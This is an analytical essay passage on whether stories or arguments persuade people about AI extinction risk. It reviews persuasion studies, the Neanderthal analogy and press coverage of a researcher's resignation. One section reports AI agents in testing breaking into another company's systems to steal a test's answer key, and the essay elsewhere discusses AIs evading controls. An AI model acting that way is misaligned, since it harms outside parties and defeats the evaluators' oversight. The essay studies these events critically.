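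Some participants also became so focused on their own predicament that they stopped thinking about policy. A reader who imagines losing a child to a chatbot's bad advice may likewise think about her child's phone rather than how governments should regulate AI companies.

The experiments compared one story with another, which is their main weakness for anyone choosing between stories and arguments. In the first experiment, the stories also differed in content. The experts' story was about a new treatment that cured a girl's cancer, while the co-written stories were about a delayed appointment. The researchers also measured everything immediately afterwards.

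### The same articles in different words

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, controlled the content more strictly. They recruited English speakers in the United States between January and May 2026 and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Most of them read seven or eight pages of ordinary explanatory articles about either language models or the systems that recommend products and films. Half of the articles used anthropomorphic language, which describes machines in human terms, and half made the same points without it. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them.

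Before and after reading, participants answered questions on five subjects: who is responsible when AI does harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. The wording made almost no difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other.

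This is the cleanest comparison of form in these studies, and it found no effect. But a few human verbs in an article about recommendation systems are only slightly vivid. They don't give readers anything to picture, as a campfire does, and the articles were deliberately neutral about whether AI is dangerous. The result is more relevant to whether journalists should avoid the word "think" than to whether Hoel should have told a story.

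A separate group of 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of unedited extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared the coming power of AI with that of nuclear weapons. Hou and colleagues included the packet to check whether a single reading could change anyone's mind, and it did. Readers became more negative about AI's effect on society, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000, meaning that the data fitted a change in views about 147,000 times better than no change. They also lost some confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of about 37.

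The packet seems to have worsened readers' opinion of AI in general, but it had no clear effect on whether they thought humans could lose control of AI, which is the belief a warning about superintelligence most needs to change. The result was inconclusive, so a modest effect on that belief is still possible.

Even the drop in confidence in safety testing may not have come from the reading. To avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and everyone got the two sets in the same order. If the second set invited more pessimistic answers, people would have seemed to lose confidence whatever they had read. Hou and colleagues could have accounted for this by comparing the Doomsday group with the other readers, but they analysed only the change within the group. The result on AI's effect on society doesn't have this problem, because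 it rests on a single question.

Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. Their data are consistent with this, but the Doomsday extracts differed from the other articles in both substance and style. They would have needed a sober version of the same warnings to separate the two effects.

### One argument at a time

In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024), Katja Grace tested arguments without stories. She and Nathan Young had written a list of ten arguments for AI Impacts, and they wondered whether the public would agree with them about which were weak. They polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Each person estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of the ten arguments or a control text, rated how compelling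 it was, and estimated the likelihood again.

In the main round of 500 people, 65% gave the same answer again, 20% (about 100 people) went up and 15% (about 75) went down. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%, presumably meaning percentage points. If people who changed their answer had been equally likely to go either way, chance would produce a gap that large between the two groups about 7% of the time, so the arguments may have had no effect.

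In the first round, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them, although many of those who lowered theirs said they had found the argument fairly compelling. Grace thinks this happened because each argument came with a list of counterarguments. When she and Young removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly overall.

Grace's explanation fits the odd combination of approval and doubt. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, for instance, includes the argument that AI may give some people the power to build a future that most others would consider catastrophic. It also lists the reply that the same is true of anything that empowers humans. A reader could think the argument is well made but the reply is better, and lower their estimate of the risk. The result would also be awkward for people who want to lead with argument because it is fairer,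 since the fairest presentation moved people away from the conclusion. But the first round had only 40 people, and Grace didn't randomly assign who saw the counterarguments, so this is weak evidence.

The answer format also affected people's estimates. Some people typed a number, some moved a slider, and some clicked a button for a range such as 5% to 25%. People who used the slider changed their estimates more in both directions, perhaps because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. People who used buttons gave much lower estimates before they had read anything. These differences make it hard to detect the effect of an argument that shifts the average by about one point. Grace calls the poll "small and scrappy" and says it involved no careful analysis or error checking.

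### Passages for experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) gave longer passages to people who know the technology. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Of these, 111 took part, about two-thirds of them academics. They rated nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", read one randomly chosen passage, and rated the statements again.

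One of the four passages, by Stuart Russell, was a measured, textbook-style explanation of the problem of giving machines the right goals. Field chose the second, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of the near future, *Situational Awareness*, as a vivid and emotional scenario, which makes it a natural contrast to Russell's. The third came from Bill Joy's older essay about the dangers of several technologies. The fourth, a WIRED article about preventing the misuse of AI, served as a baseline because it didn't mention extinction.

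Opinions moved slightly towards concern after the reading, but Field found no significant difference between the passages. The experts rated Russell's passage the most plausible and convincing. When Field asked what was wrong with the readings, one person wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Two others complained about naive extrapolation from trends.

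Field takes the small shifts as a sign that experts' worldviews are too robust for a short text to disturb. He may be right, but his study was too small to show it. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage. A simple comparison of two groups that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, almost three times the average effect of the fear appeals that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled. Field's before-and-after ratings make the study somewhat more sensitive, but it could easily have missed a useful difference between the Russell and Aschenbrenner passages.

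The passages also had different authors, arguments and subjects. Experts may have preferred Russell's because he wrote a standard textbook in their field, because his argument was better, or because his tone was calmer. Only the last reason would be evidence against vivid framing.

Field also found that the experts who were least worried about AI tended to know least about AI safety research. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field concludes that communicators should begin by explaining the concepts. The advice is sensible, but the finding deserves more doubt than it has received, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about how to control it. The sample also included safety researchers,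 mostly from a single fellowship, who both knew the terms and were worried.

### An evening at Harvard

Talks and debates reach people in a more natural setting, but it is harder to tell what changed their minds. On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes, then discussed the case for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised objections, and took audience questions. Kestin and Soares (2026) report what the audience thought in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

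About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed a survey both before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer moved up one option, from 40–60% to 60–80%, and the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

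Newcomers to the subject raised their estimates most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about it before, nine raised their estimates, nobody lowered theirs, and the average rose by 12 points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, the average rose by 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have learned more from the objections, such as the possibility that language models already understand human values, but this can only be a guess because just two experts lowered their estimates.

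Confidence also increased, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, with the largest increase among people with little prior knowledge. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign of greater clarity. However, an hour with a persuasive speaker could make people more confident whether or not he was right, and those with little prior knowledge would be the least able to judge whether he was.

The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the talk from the effect of answering the same question twice with the speaker in the room. The audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and their median answer beforehand was about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023. The speaker also co-wrote the paper with one other person. The paper acknowledges most of these problems. The evening combined a talk, a debate and questions, so nobody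 can tell how much of the six-point change came from an argument, from a story, or from liking Soares.

### The Munk Debate

The audience at a better-known debate moved the other way. On 22 June 2023, the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for it, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion, and 92% said they might change their minds.

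The first result published after the debate put support for the motion at 61%. The organisers later corrected it to 64%, as a commenter noted under *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023). Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) now lists a three-point swing and a win for the opponents. The series awards victory to the side that gains support, so LeCun and Mitchell won even though nearly two-thirds of the voters still disagreed with them.

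The vote is weak evidence even of that small swing. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers collected the final votes by email. Von Wendt notes that outsiders don't know how many people replied. A random sample of 500 audience members would have a margin of error of about four points, which is larger than the swing. The people who replied probably weren't a random sample, because those who felt strongly about the result had more reason to reply.

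Munk Debates (2023) also announced that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions, but the figures show only the net change. If 20% of people had switched to the opponents and 17% to the supporters, the swing would still have been three points. To count everyone who changed their opinion, the organisers would have had to match each person's two votes, as Kestin and Soares did.

Von Wendt, who firmly sided with Bengio and Tegmark, blames their defeat partly on the form of their arguments. He thinks a newcomer would have found them hard to follow, whereas everyone already knows the idea that people have always been afraid of new technology. He admits this is speculation. One of his commenters thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points but still moved towards Bengio's view, mainly because the sceptics had told him nothing new. Like the people in Grace's first round,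 he preferred one side's arguments but moved towards the other's conclusion, which researchers will miss if they ask only which message is more compelling.

The 67% figure is also dated. People voted only months after first encountering chatbots through ChatGPT and Bing, and Ward and Grace collected their data before AI agents became common at work. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports a more recent NBC News poll in which American voters had a worse net opinion of AI than of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency.

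### What the designs can show

The table sets the studies side by side. "Same content" means that the versions differed in form but made the same claims.

| Study | People | What it compared | Main result | Same content? | Control group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward's thesis | 1,794 | One victim or statistics | Concern rose 0.06 more with a victim | Roughly | No |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | 1,007 and 894 | Personal story, experts' story or irrelevant writing | Attitudes 0.16 and 0.54 SD above the experts' story | No | Yes |
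| Hou and colleagues, wording | 718 | Human or neutral terms for AI | Almost no difference | Yes | Neutral version |
| Hou and colleagues, Doomsday | 97 | Before and after warnings | More negative about AI; loss of control unclear | No | Not in the analysis |
| Grace | 500 in main round | Ten arguments and a control text | 20% went up, 15% down | No | Yes |
| Field | 87 after the reading | Four passages | No significant difference | No | WIRED article |
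| Kestin and Soares | 89 | Before and after an event | Average rose from 50.5% to 56.9% | No | No |
| Munk Debates | Unknown | Before and after a debate | Support fell from 67% to 64% | No | No |

Only the wording experiment keeps the content the same across versions. Ward's comes fairly close, but readers could learn how common the problem was from her statistics and not from the victim's story. Arguably, the statistics gave people better grounds for concern but made them less concerned than the story did.

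None of these studies followed up with participants, so they can't show whether the effects of a story about AI last longer than those of an argument. They measured concern, support or estimated probability, not whether people became more accurate. Hou and colleagues did test reading comprehension, but only to exclude careless readers. Researchers at the University of Zurich have studied the separate question of whether extinction stories distract people from present harms.

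Accuracy is hard to measure when nobody knows the right probability of extinction, but researchers could test readers on what is known. After people read Hoel's scene, researchers could ask them whether archaeologists have found that Neanderthals welcomed *Homo sapiens* into their camps, and whether scholars still argue about why the Neanderthals died out. The answers would help distinguish messages that raise concern and leave readers better informed from those that raise concern but leave readers mistaken.

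Nobody has tested the campfire scene against its own premises. Grace's survey probably included the second species argument, which is close to those premises. But with 500 people split across 11 texts, only about 45 would have read it, and none of them read the scene. A direct test would give one group the scene, a second the numbered premises and a third an unrelated text, then question all three again some weeks later. If the effects of the scene and the premises differed by only 0.1 standard deviations, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to detect the difference reliably, nearly as many as Ward had in her whole study.

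## What the campfire scene gets right and wrong

An experiment could show whether Hoel's campfire scene changes minds. But it should change them only if *Homo sapiens* displaced the Neanderthals because it was more capable, and if the Neanderthals' fate is a fair guide to what AI could do to humans.

The table compares the parts of the scene with the AI case.

| Part of the comparison | Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* | Humans and AI | Verdict |
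|---|---|---|---|
| Who arrives | A separate people from another continent | Systems that companies build and people already use | Fails |
| Who chooses | The hosts, in Hoel's scene; nobody knows whether real Neanderthals had a choice | Companies, their customers and governments | Matches the scene, though perhaps not the history |
| Shared needs | The same game, plants and shelter | Electricity and chips for AI, food and oxygen for humans | Fails |
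| Competition for land and food | Probable | Possible over land and energy, if AI systems pursue goals that conflict with people's | Unknown |
| Reproduction | Children, over many years | Copies, as fast as the hardware allows | Fails |
| Interbreeding | Yes | None | Fails |
| Who designed whom | Neither | Humans design and train AI | Fails |
| Who is more able | Disputed | AI at some tasks, and perhaps later at nearly all | Unknown |

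Most of the rows fail, but some of the failures make Hoel's case stronger. *Homo sapiens* took thousands of years to fill Europe, whereas a program can copy itself quickly if it has computers to run on. In a later post in The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel adds that a brain has to fit through a birth canal and limit its energy use, while developers can keep enlarging an artificial network as long as they can supply the computing power. For now, the copies still depend on people to supply that power.

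The difference in needs is more reassuring. *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a 2023 opinion piece in Scientific American, points out that machines need neither oxygen nor organic food, and suggests that people might persuade them to mine the outer planets. People and data centres don't have to compete for food, as two peoples who hunt the same deer do, but they might still compete for land. Hoel's other story, about the parking lot, illustrates this better, because the builders want only the ground and have no interest in what the animals eat.

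The same article predicts that AI will develop inside existing organisations, such as a company with a human owner and machines that run its operations and research. In that case nobody arrives at the campfire, and there may never be two clear sides. The article argues that these hybrids pose the most immediate danger, because the AI's human partners may want to dominate even if the AI does not. Roberts asked on EconTalk why an AI would want to destroy anyone. A human owner is a partial answer, because the owner might supply a motive, at least for domination.

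The scene's most serious flaw as an analogy is that humans create AI, while Neanderthals did not create modern humans. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, admits that his own analogy is "very much broken" in the same way, since ants and humans both evolved. This doesn't matter for his purpose, which is only to imagine what it would be like for a far more intelligent being to serve a simpler one. It does matter for Hoel's warning about how things could turn out, because people can test an AI system, retrain it or decline to release it, and Neanderthals had no such options.

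The invitation is the part of the scene that fits AI best, because people are choosing to build these systems and expect to gain from them. It is also the part with the least basis in Neanderthal history, since Hoel made it up.

### Why the Neanderthals disappeared

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for nearly 400,000 years and vanished around 40,000 years ago. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) sorts the explanations into four groups, which can overlap: small and fragile populations, changes in the environment, competition with *Homo sapiens*, and absorption through interbreeding. *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology* (Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt, 2021) reports a survey of 216 specialists. Their prevailing view was that the main cause was demography, meaning the size and structure of the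 Neanderthal population.

Small groups can die out without any enemy. Close relatives have children together, and the children are less healthy. People who live far apart struggle to find mates, which biologists call an Allee effect. A run of bad luck, such as several years with hardly any girls born, can wipe out a group. According to Live Science's *Did modern humans wipe out the Neanderthals?*, Neanderthal groups had fewer than 20 adults, and the archaeologist April Nowell says that just a 1.5% fall in infant survival could have led to extinction within 2,000 years.

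*Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient* (2019) modelled these effects and concluded that they might have been enough to cause the Neanderthals' extinction, even without competition from *Homo sapiens*. If that is what happened, the campfire scene has no bearing on AI, because the guests made no difference. But the paper also raises the obvious question of why Neanderthals, who had lived in small populations for hundreds of thousands of years, took so long to die out.

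Two studies from 2026 give conflicting evidence on Neanderthal inbreeding. In March, *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* reported that almost all late Neanderthals, from Spain to the Caucasus, belonged to one branch of the mitochondrial family tree. Its senior author, Cosimo Posth, says in Live Science's *'Major disruption in Neanderthal history'* that this branch replaced Europe's other lineages after about 65,000 years ago, and that the survivors' low genetic diversity "might have played a role in their extinction".

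*Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, June 2026) presents genetic data from 27 Neanderthals in Belgium and France. The best genome, from an individual who lived about 45,000 years ago, showed no sign of recent inbreeding. Harmful mutations had not built up over time either, so the team, which again included Posth, argues against genetic decline as the main cause of extinction. Mitochondrial DNA passes only from mother to child and so records a single line of ancestors, while the rest of the genome records many, which makes the June paper the better guide to inbreeding. The clearest cases of inbreeding come from the Altai Mountains in Siberia, where Neanderthals lived in smaller and more isolated groups, according to *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure*. Two of the Altai individuals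 died more than 60,000 years before Neanderthals went extinct.

A worsening climate doesn't explain the Neanderthals' disappearance well on its own. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* reports that the area suitable for Neanderthals stayed stable or grew while their numbers fell. They had also come close to dying out about 135,000 and 100,000 years ago, and recovered both times. Climate may have mattered more in particular regions. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* describes simulations of Spain and Portugal, and Archaeology magazine reports that Neanderthals and modern humans never met in most of the runs. Neanderthals may therefore have disappeared from some areas before modern humans arrived.

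### Newcomers without an advantage

The study most relevant to Hoel's argument, *Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens' dispersal*, came out in November 2026. Marco Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues estimated how many people prehistoric Europe could feed at different times, then ran thousands of simulations in which bands of people grew, moved, met and died out. Only some of the simulations included *Homo sapiens*.

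Infobae's *Cómo el Homo sapiens habría sellado el destino de los neandertales* (2026) reports that Neanderthals survived in 98% of simulations when *Homo sapiens* numbers stayed low, even if the environment changed drastically. Extinction became much more likely when *Homo sapiens* multiplied and spread. Neanderthals would normally have returned to the land they had abandoned during a bad period, but now *Homo sapiens* was in the way. The remaining bands lost touch with each other and, once isolated, died out sooner.

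The newcomers did not need to be cleverer or better armed for this to happen. Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues write that their arrival made extinction more likely "without requiring a selective advantage". The newcomers may have had an advantage in numbers, since Infobae's *La expansión del Homo sapiens determinó la desaparición del neandertal* (2026) reports that they could reach population densities about 25% higher than the Neanderthals'. But simulations only show what could have happened under the rules the researchers chose, and the team presents its conclusions cautiously.

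Other research on contact between bands partly supports this account. According to ScienceAlert, the anthropologist Ariane Burke and her team found that areas best suited to Neanderthals were less well connected than those suited to *Homo sapiens*. Burke compares networks between groups to a safety net, because people in trouble could learn where the herds had gone or use a neighbour's territory for a while. However, Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found signs of good connections among the last Neanderthals of northwestern Europe, so isolation can't have been equally severe everywhere.

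The remaining possibility is that *Homo sapiens* absorbed the Neanderthals. Amadei and colleagues show mathematically that small groups of *Homo sapiens* could have replaced nearly all Neanderthal genes in 10,000 to 30,000 years by repeatedly joining Neanderthal communities and having children there. Their model requires only that the newcomers came from a far larger population, not that either species had an advantage.

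The DNA doesn't fit this very well. If Neanderthal communities were absorbing newcomers, some late Neanderthals should have had recent *Homo sapiens* ancestors. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues say that researchers have found no such ancestry in any of the 16 Neanderthals from the last 50,000 years for whom they have nuclear DNA. Yet all 13 *Homo sapiens* genomes from Eurasia that are more than 40,000 years old contain Neanderthal DNA. Perhaps the children of mixed couples usually grew up with *Homo sapiens*. That would have taken people from Neanderthal groups, but by a different process from the one in the model. Timing is also a problem, because the two species overlapped in Europe for perhaps 2,600 to 7,000 years, although they had interbred long before that.

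### What is left of the killing

Hoel writes in The Intrinsic Perspective that "we likely murdered the lot", and calls it a genocide. The physical evidence for this is thin. A Neanderthal man from Saint-Césaire in France had a skull fracture from a sharp implement, and another from Shanidar Cave in Iraq had a partly healed stab wound in a rib. As Live Science reports, nobody can tell whether *Homo sapiens* or other Neanderthals attacked them, and archaeologists have found no site where *Homo sapiens* clearly massacred Neanderthals. Remains from the period are rare, so some killing may well have happened without leaving a trace, but "almost certainly" is still far too strong.

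It is still reasonable to make the weaker claim that *Homo sapiens* contributed to the Neanderthals' extinction, probably by taking up land and food. Neanderthals had survived severe cold periods but died out as *Homo sapiens* spread, and the November simulations show how the newcomers' presence alone could have been enough.

The weakest claim is that they did so because they were more capable. Villa and Roebroeks (2014) note in *Neandertal Demise* that people usually regard *Homo sapiens* as superior in weapons and in ways of getting food, an assumption they call a "superiority complex" in their subtitle. The archaeologist Rebecca Wragg Sykes, writing in Pioneer Works' *Close Encounters in the Fourth Dimension*, says that Neanderthals could do much of what scholars once thought beyond them, such as hunting small game and eating seafood. She adds that many early *Homo sapiens* groups that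 entered Eurasia also died out. On the other side, researchers have grown tiny clumps of brain tissue with Neanderthal-like genes, and their neurons fired more chaotically and made fewer connections than those in modern human tissue. But this result is far from showing that Neanderthals were worse at getting food.

Hoel answers that the Neanderthals are dead either way, but what killed them matters for any lesson about AI. If *Homo sapiens* prevailed through numbers, the closest parallel in AI is the ability to make copies, which Hoel discusses elsewhere in his essay but leaves out of the scene. A million moderately capable systems might then match the history better than one brilliant system.

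The real encounter was also slower than the scene, which places the hosts' mistake on a single evening. Even the shortest estimate of the overlap in Europe covers about a hundred generations. Wragg Sykes also notes that researchers can't easily tell whether the sex between the two species was affectionate, casual or forced. Some meetings may have been as friendly as the one Hoel describes, but no evidence suggests that friendliness doomed the Neanderthals.

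### Dogs, bacteria and other precedents

A reader who accepts that *Homo sapiens* helped drive the Neanderthals to extinction still has only one case, and Hoel picked it. Her estimate of the risk will depend heavily on her choice of reference class, forecasters' term for the set of past cases they treat as comparable.

The record is dreadful for other human species, since none is left, and it is also bad for large animals that met humans for the first time. The forum post *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, by kpurens, argues that extinctions followed people to Australia, the Americas and the islands of Polynesia. American animals had survived many similar changes of climate before people came. The post concedes that Africa lost far fewer large animals, and explains this by their having evolved alongside humans. This explanation offers less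 hope for people facing AI than kpurens suggests, because AI systems change in months, too quickly for human bodies to evolve alongside them.

If the class is all living things, most have survived humans so far. The Scientific American article observes that bacteria did not vanish when animals evolved, and that some began living in animals' guts. New ways of living don't necessarily remove the old ones. If the class is new technologies, none has caused human extinction.

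Optimists' favourite example is dogs, which have done well because people find them useful or pleasant and have bred them over many generations to be more so. If humans were in the same position, they would be alive and perhaps well fed, but somebody else would decide where they lived and whether they had children. Cattle are also under human control, and although they are extremely numerous, people eat them. Even if humans survived, a future as contented pets might count as an existential catastrophe.

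Gut bacteria survive because they help their hosts, or at least take little from them. Dogs survive because they are useful to people, and city mice, as Mowshowitz told Roberts, because they are too expensive to remove. The Scientific American article describes how coexistence could go wrong for humans, using two imaginary countries run by AI. One devotes itself to its people's pleasures, while the other puts less into them and more into resources and better technology. The second grows stronger, may take over the first, and could eventually decide to do without its humans. People who expect a symbiosis with AI therefore need to explain what humans would offer, or why keeping them would continue to take few resources.

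People who worry about AI have a fair reply to the happier examples. Brumfiel's NPR story *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* quoted Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of MIRI, who said that humans had driven many species extinct without meaning to, because those species were in the way of something people wanted to do. Some dogs live contentedly with people, but these extinctions still show that a more capable species can destroy a less capable one without hating it, and that is relevant evidence about AI.

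But it is evidence that this sometimes happens. Soares, who told Samuel that he put the risk above 95%, needs the much stronger claim that it happens by default unless the stronger party shares the weaker one's values. The history of other species doesn't establish that, because too many have survived humans, often by being useful or not worth the trouble. That history supports Hoel's argument about prudence much better than a confident prediction of doom.

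### Five steps and a vivid detail

A storyteller has to fill in the steps between the campfire and the end of humanity. In the five-step version below, each step has an invented probability of 80%, assuming that the earlier ones have happened. The figures in brackets give the chance that all the steps so far have happened.

1. A company builds an AI system more capable than people at nearly all work (80%).
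2. The system pursues goals that conflict with human welfare (64%).
3. It gets around the controls that people put on it (51%).
4. It takes over resources that people need to live (41%).
5. Humanity dies out (33%).

The arithmetic is the same as for an argument with five premises, so the whole story probably won't happen. If the storyteller adds that the AI kills people with an engineered virus, and that method has an even chance given the rest of the story, the probability of the full story falls to about 16%. But many readers will find this version more believable because they can now see how people would die.

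Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported this kind of mistake in 1983. They described a woman called Linda, who was outspoken and had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. About 85% of one group of students thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction effect, or the conjunction fallacy. The extra detail fits Linda better, and people mistake the better fit for a higher probability.

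Tversky and Kahneman found the same thing among professional forecasters. They asked some to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked others to estimate the chance that both the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though the combination was less likely.

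Some of this is reasonable. A forecaster who had forgotten about Poland may be right to raise her estimate of a collapse in relations when she is reminded that Poland could cause one. But her estimate of a collapse from any cause must be at least as high as her estimate of a collapse over Poland. Similarly, the virus may remind a reader of a danger she had overlooked, but she can't consistently think death by virus is more likely than death from any cause.

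The campfire scene is too short to do much damage of this kind by itself. Its details are about the Neanderthals' hospitality, and it includes none of the five steps. A reader who finds the scene convincing has probably filled in the steps herself without noticing how many there are.

### From 5% to 20%

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will displace humanity. She hears the campfire scene and moves to 20%. Her odds were 1 to 19 and are now 1 to 4, so she has multiplied them by 4.75. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, this is correct only if she was 4.75 times as likely to hear the scene if the claim is true as if it is false.

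It is hard to see how the scene could be evidence that strong. The Neanderthals died out whether or not AI is dangerous, and Hoel could have written the same three sentences about an AI that later turned out to be harmless. His judgement that AI is worrying may count for something, but she could have learned it from a sentence saying he was worried.

The history might justify a smaller change if it was new to her. Suppose she is considering a general rule that more capable beings displace less capable ones, and she expects AI to displace humanity if and only if the rule holds. Suppose also that the Neanderthals' fate was 90% likely if the rule is true and 45% likely if it is false. The ratio of 2 raises her estimate of the chance that AI will displace humanity from 5% to about 9.5%. If she then reads that *Homo sapiens* could have displaced the Neanderthals without being more capable, she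 might raise the 45% to 75%. The ratio then drops to 1.2, and her estimate drops to about 6%. Even that is generous, because she has assumed that the rule would apply to AI, and most rows in the table give reasons it might not.

A better defence is that she may never have thought seriously about AI and said 5% only to be polite. In that case, the scene made her notice a possibility she had been ignoring, and she corrected a careless estimate. That is a legitimate use of a story, and close to what McKee wants from one. But she should then give the same attention to possibilities she hasn't heard a story about. Her opinion depends on who spoke to her last if hearing about Cowen's dogs would bring her back to 5%.

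### A real break-in, retold

Real incidents are better evidence than an imaginary campfire, but people turn them into stories too. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face. Brumfiel said on NPR that the agents decided to try to steal the answer key to their test, and that more than a thousand of them organised themselves and more or less elected a leader. He said this echoed the paperclip problem, a thought experiment in which an AI given the simple task of making paperclips uses up more and more of the world's resources and gets rid of the humans who try to shut it down. Brumfiel admitted that it sounds "kind of silly", but saw a similarity in how single-mindedly the agents pursued the answer key.

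Most people have known a pupil who would steal the answers, so listeners can grasp this version at once. But the agents' motive is harder to observe than the break-in. Agents that were trying to find out how the test was graded might have behaved in much the same way. Locking the answers away would stop agents that wanted to steal them, but agents that wanted to understand the grading might need a different remedy.

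The paperclip comparison holds up fairly well whatever the motive was. The agents had a narrow task, harmed an outside company while doing it, and carried on although they apparently understood that people didn't want them to. But they did not seize the world's resources or kill anyone to avoid being shut down. The incident is good evidence for the third of the five steps, in which an AI gets around the controls on it, because a break-in like this is much more likely if capable systems tend to do that than if they don't. It is therefore a reason to worry more about that step, which a campfire story is not. The incident has much less to do with the fifth step.

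Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, is calmer, and Brumfiel quotes him offering to bet that the companies will be able to prevent any of the recent incidents from happening again. His view rests on the table's row about who designed whom, because engineers can repair what they have built. Bourgon thinks it matters more that the agents "just did not seem to care". Since new discoveries about Neanderthals can't show which of them is right, later incidents will help show it.

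## What relying on vivid framing can cost

A frightening message can persuade people and still do harm. Critics say it leaves people with weakly held beliefs, pushes governments to pass bad laws, tires its audience, sounds like a film plot or an advertisement, and distracts from the harm AI already does. Critics made most of these complaints within a few days of each other in September 2026, after a junior researcher left his job.

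### How a resignation became a headline

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, his claim that "the people building AI" sincerely thought it "could kill us all" by 2030 spread widely.

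Coxon's warning was vivid because it put everyone's death within about four years and came with the story of a man walking out on his employer, though Coxon described no scene like Hoel's campfire.

Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, replied that Coxon was right. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He also said that the risk from current models was low and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence.

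The Australian news site The Nightly headlined its report *Anthropic researchers warn AI could ‘kill all humans’ within a decade*. The Indian broadcaster NDTV used *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*. Both headlines keep the word "could", but neither gives Hubinger's figure. Readers had to read past the headline, or look elsewhere, to learn that neither man thought today's models could cause extinction.

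The same thing happened to a poll a week later. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) combines three answers in its headline figure. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports them separately: of 2,064 adults surveyed for Politico between 13 and 15 September, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The largest group within the 63% chose "moderate", which may or may not amount to fear.

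Hubinger's figure is the closest thing to analysis in the exchange, but it seems to have alarmed people at least as much as Coxon's wording. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a lab, but hardly anyone would accept that risk from a plane. It asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison shows why outsiders were shocked, but it also makes the number look firmer than it is, because Hubinger has no equivalent of the flights and crashes that aircraft engineers can count. The newsletter Big Technology complained that adding a percentage makes such guesses "seem math-based".

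Coxon's phrase "the people building AI" also covered more people than he could speak for. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which extinction was not among AI researchers' ten most common concerns. Coxon was talking about colleagues at two companies, and a person can believe that extinction is possible while worrying more about something else, so the survey does not refute him. But a reader who took him to mean the whole field was misinformed.

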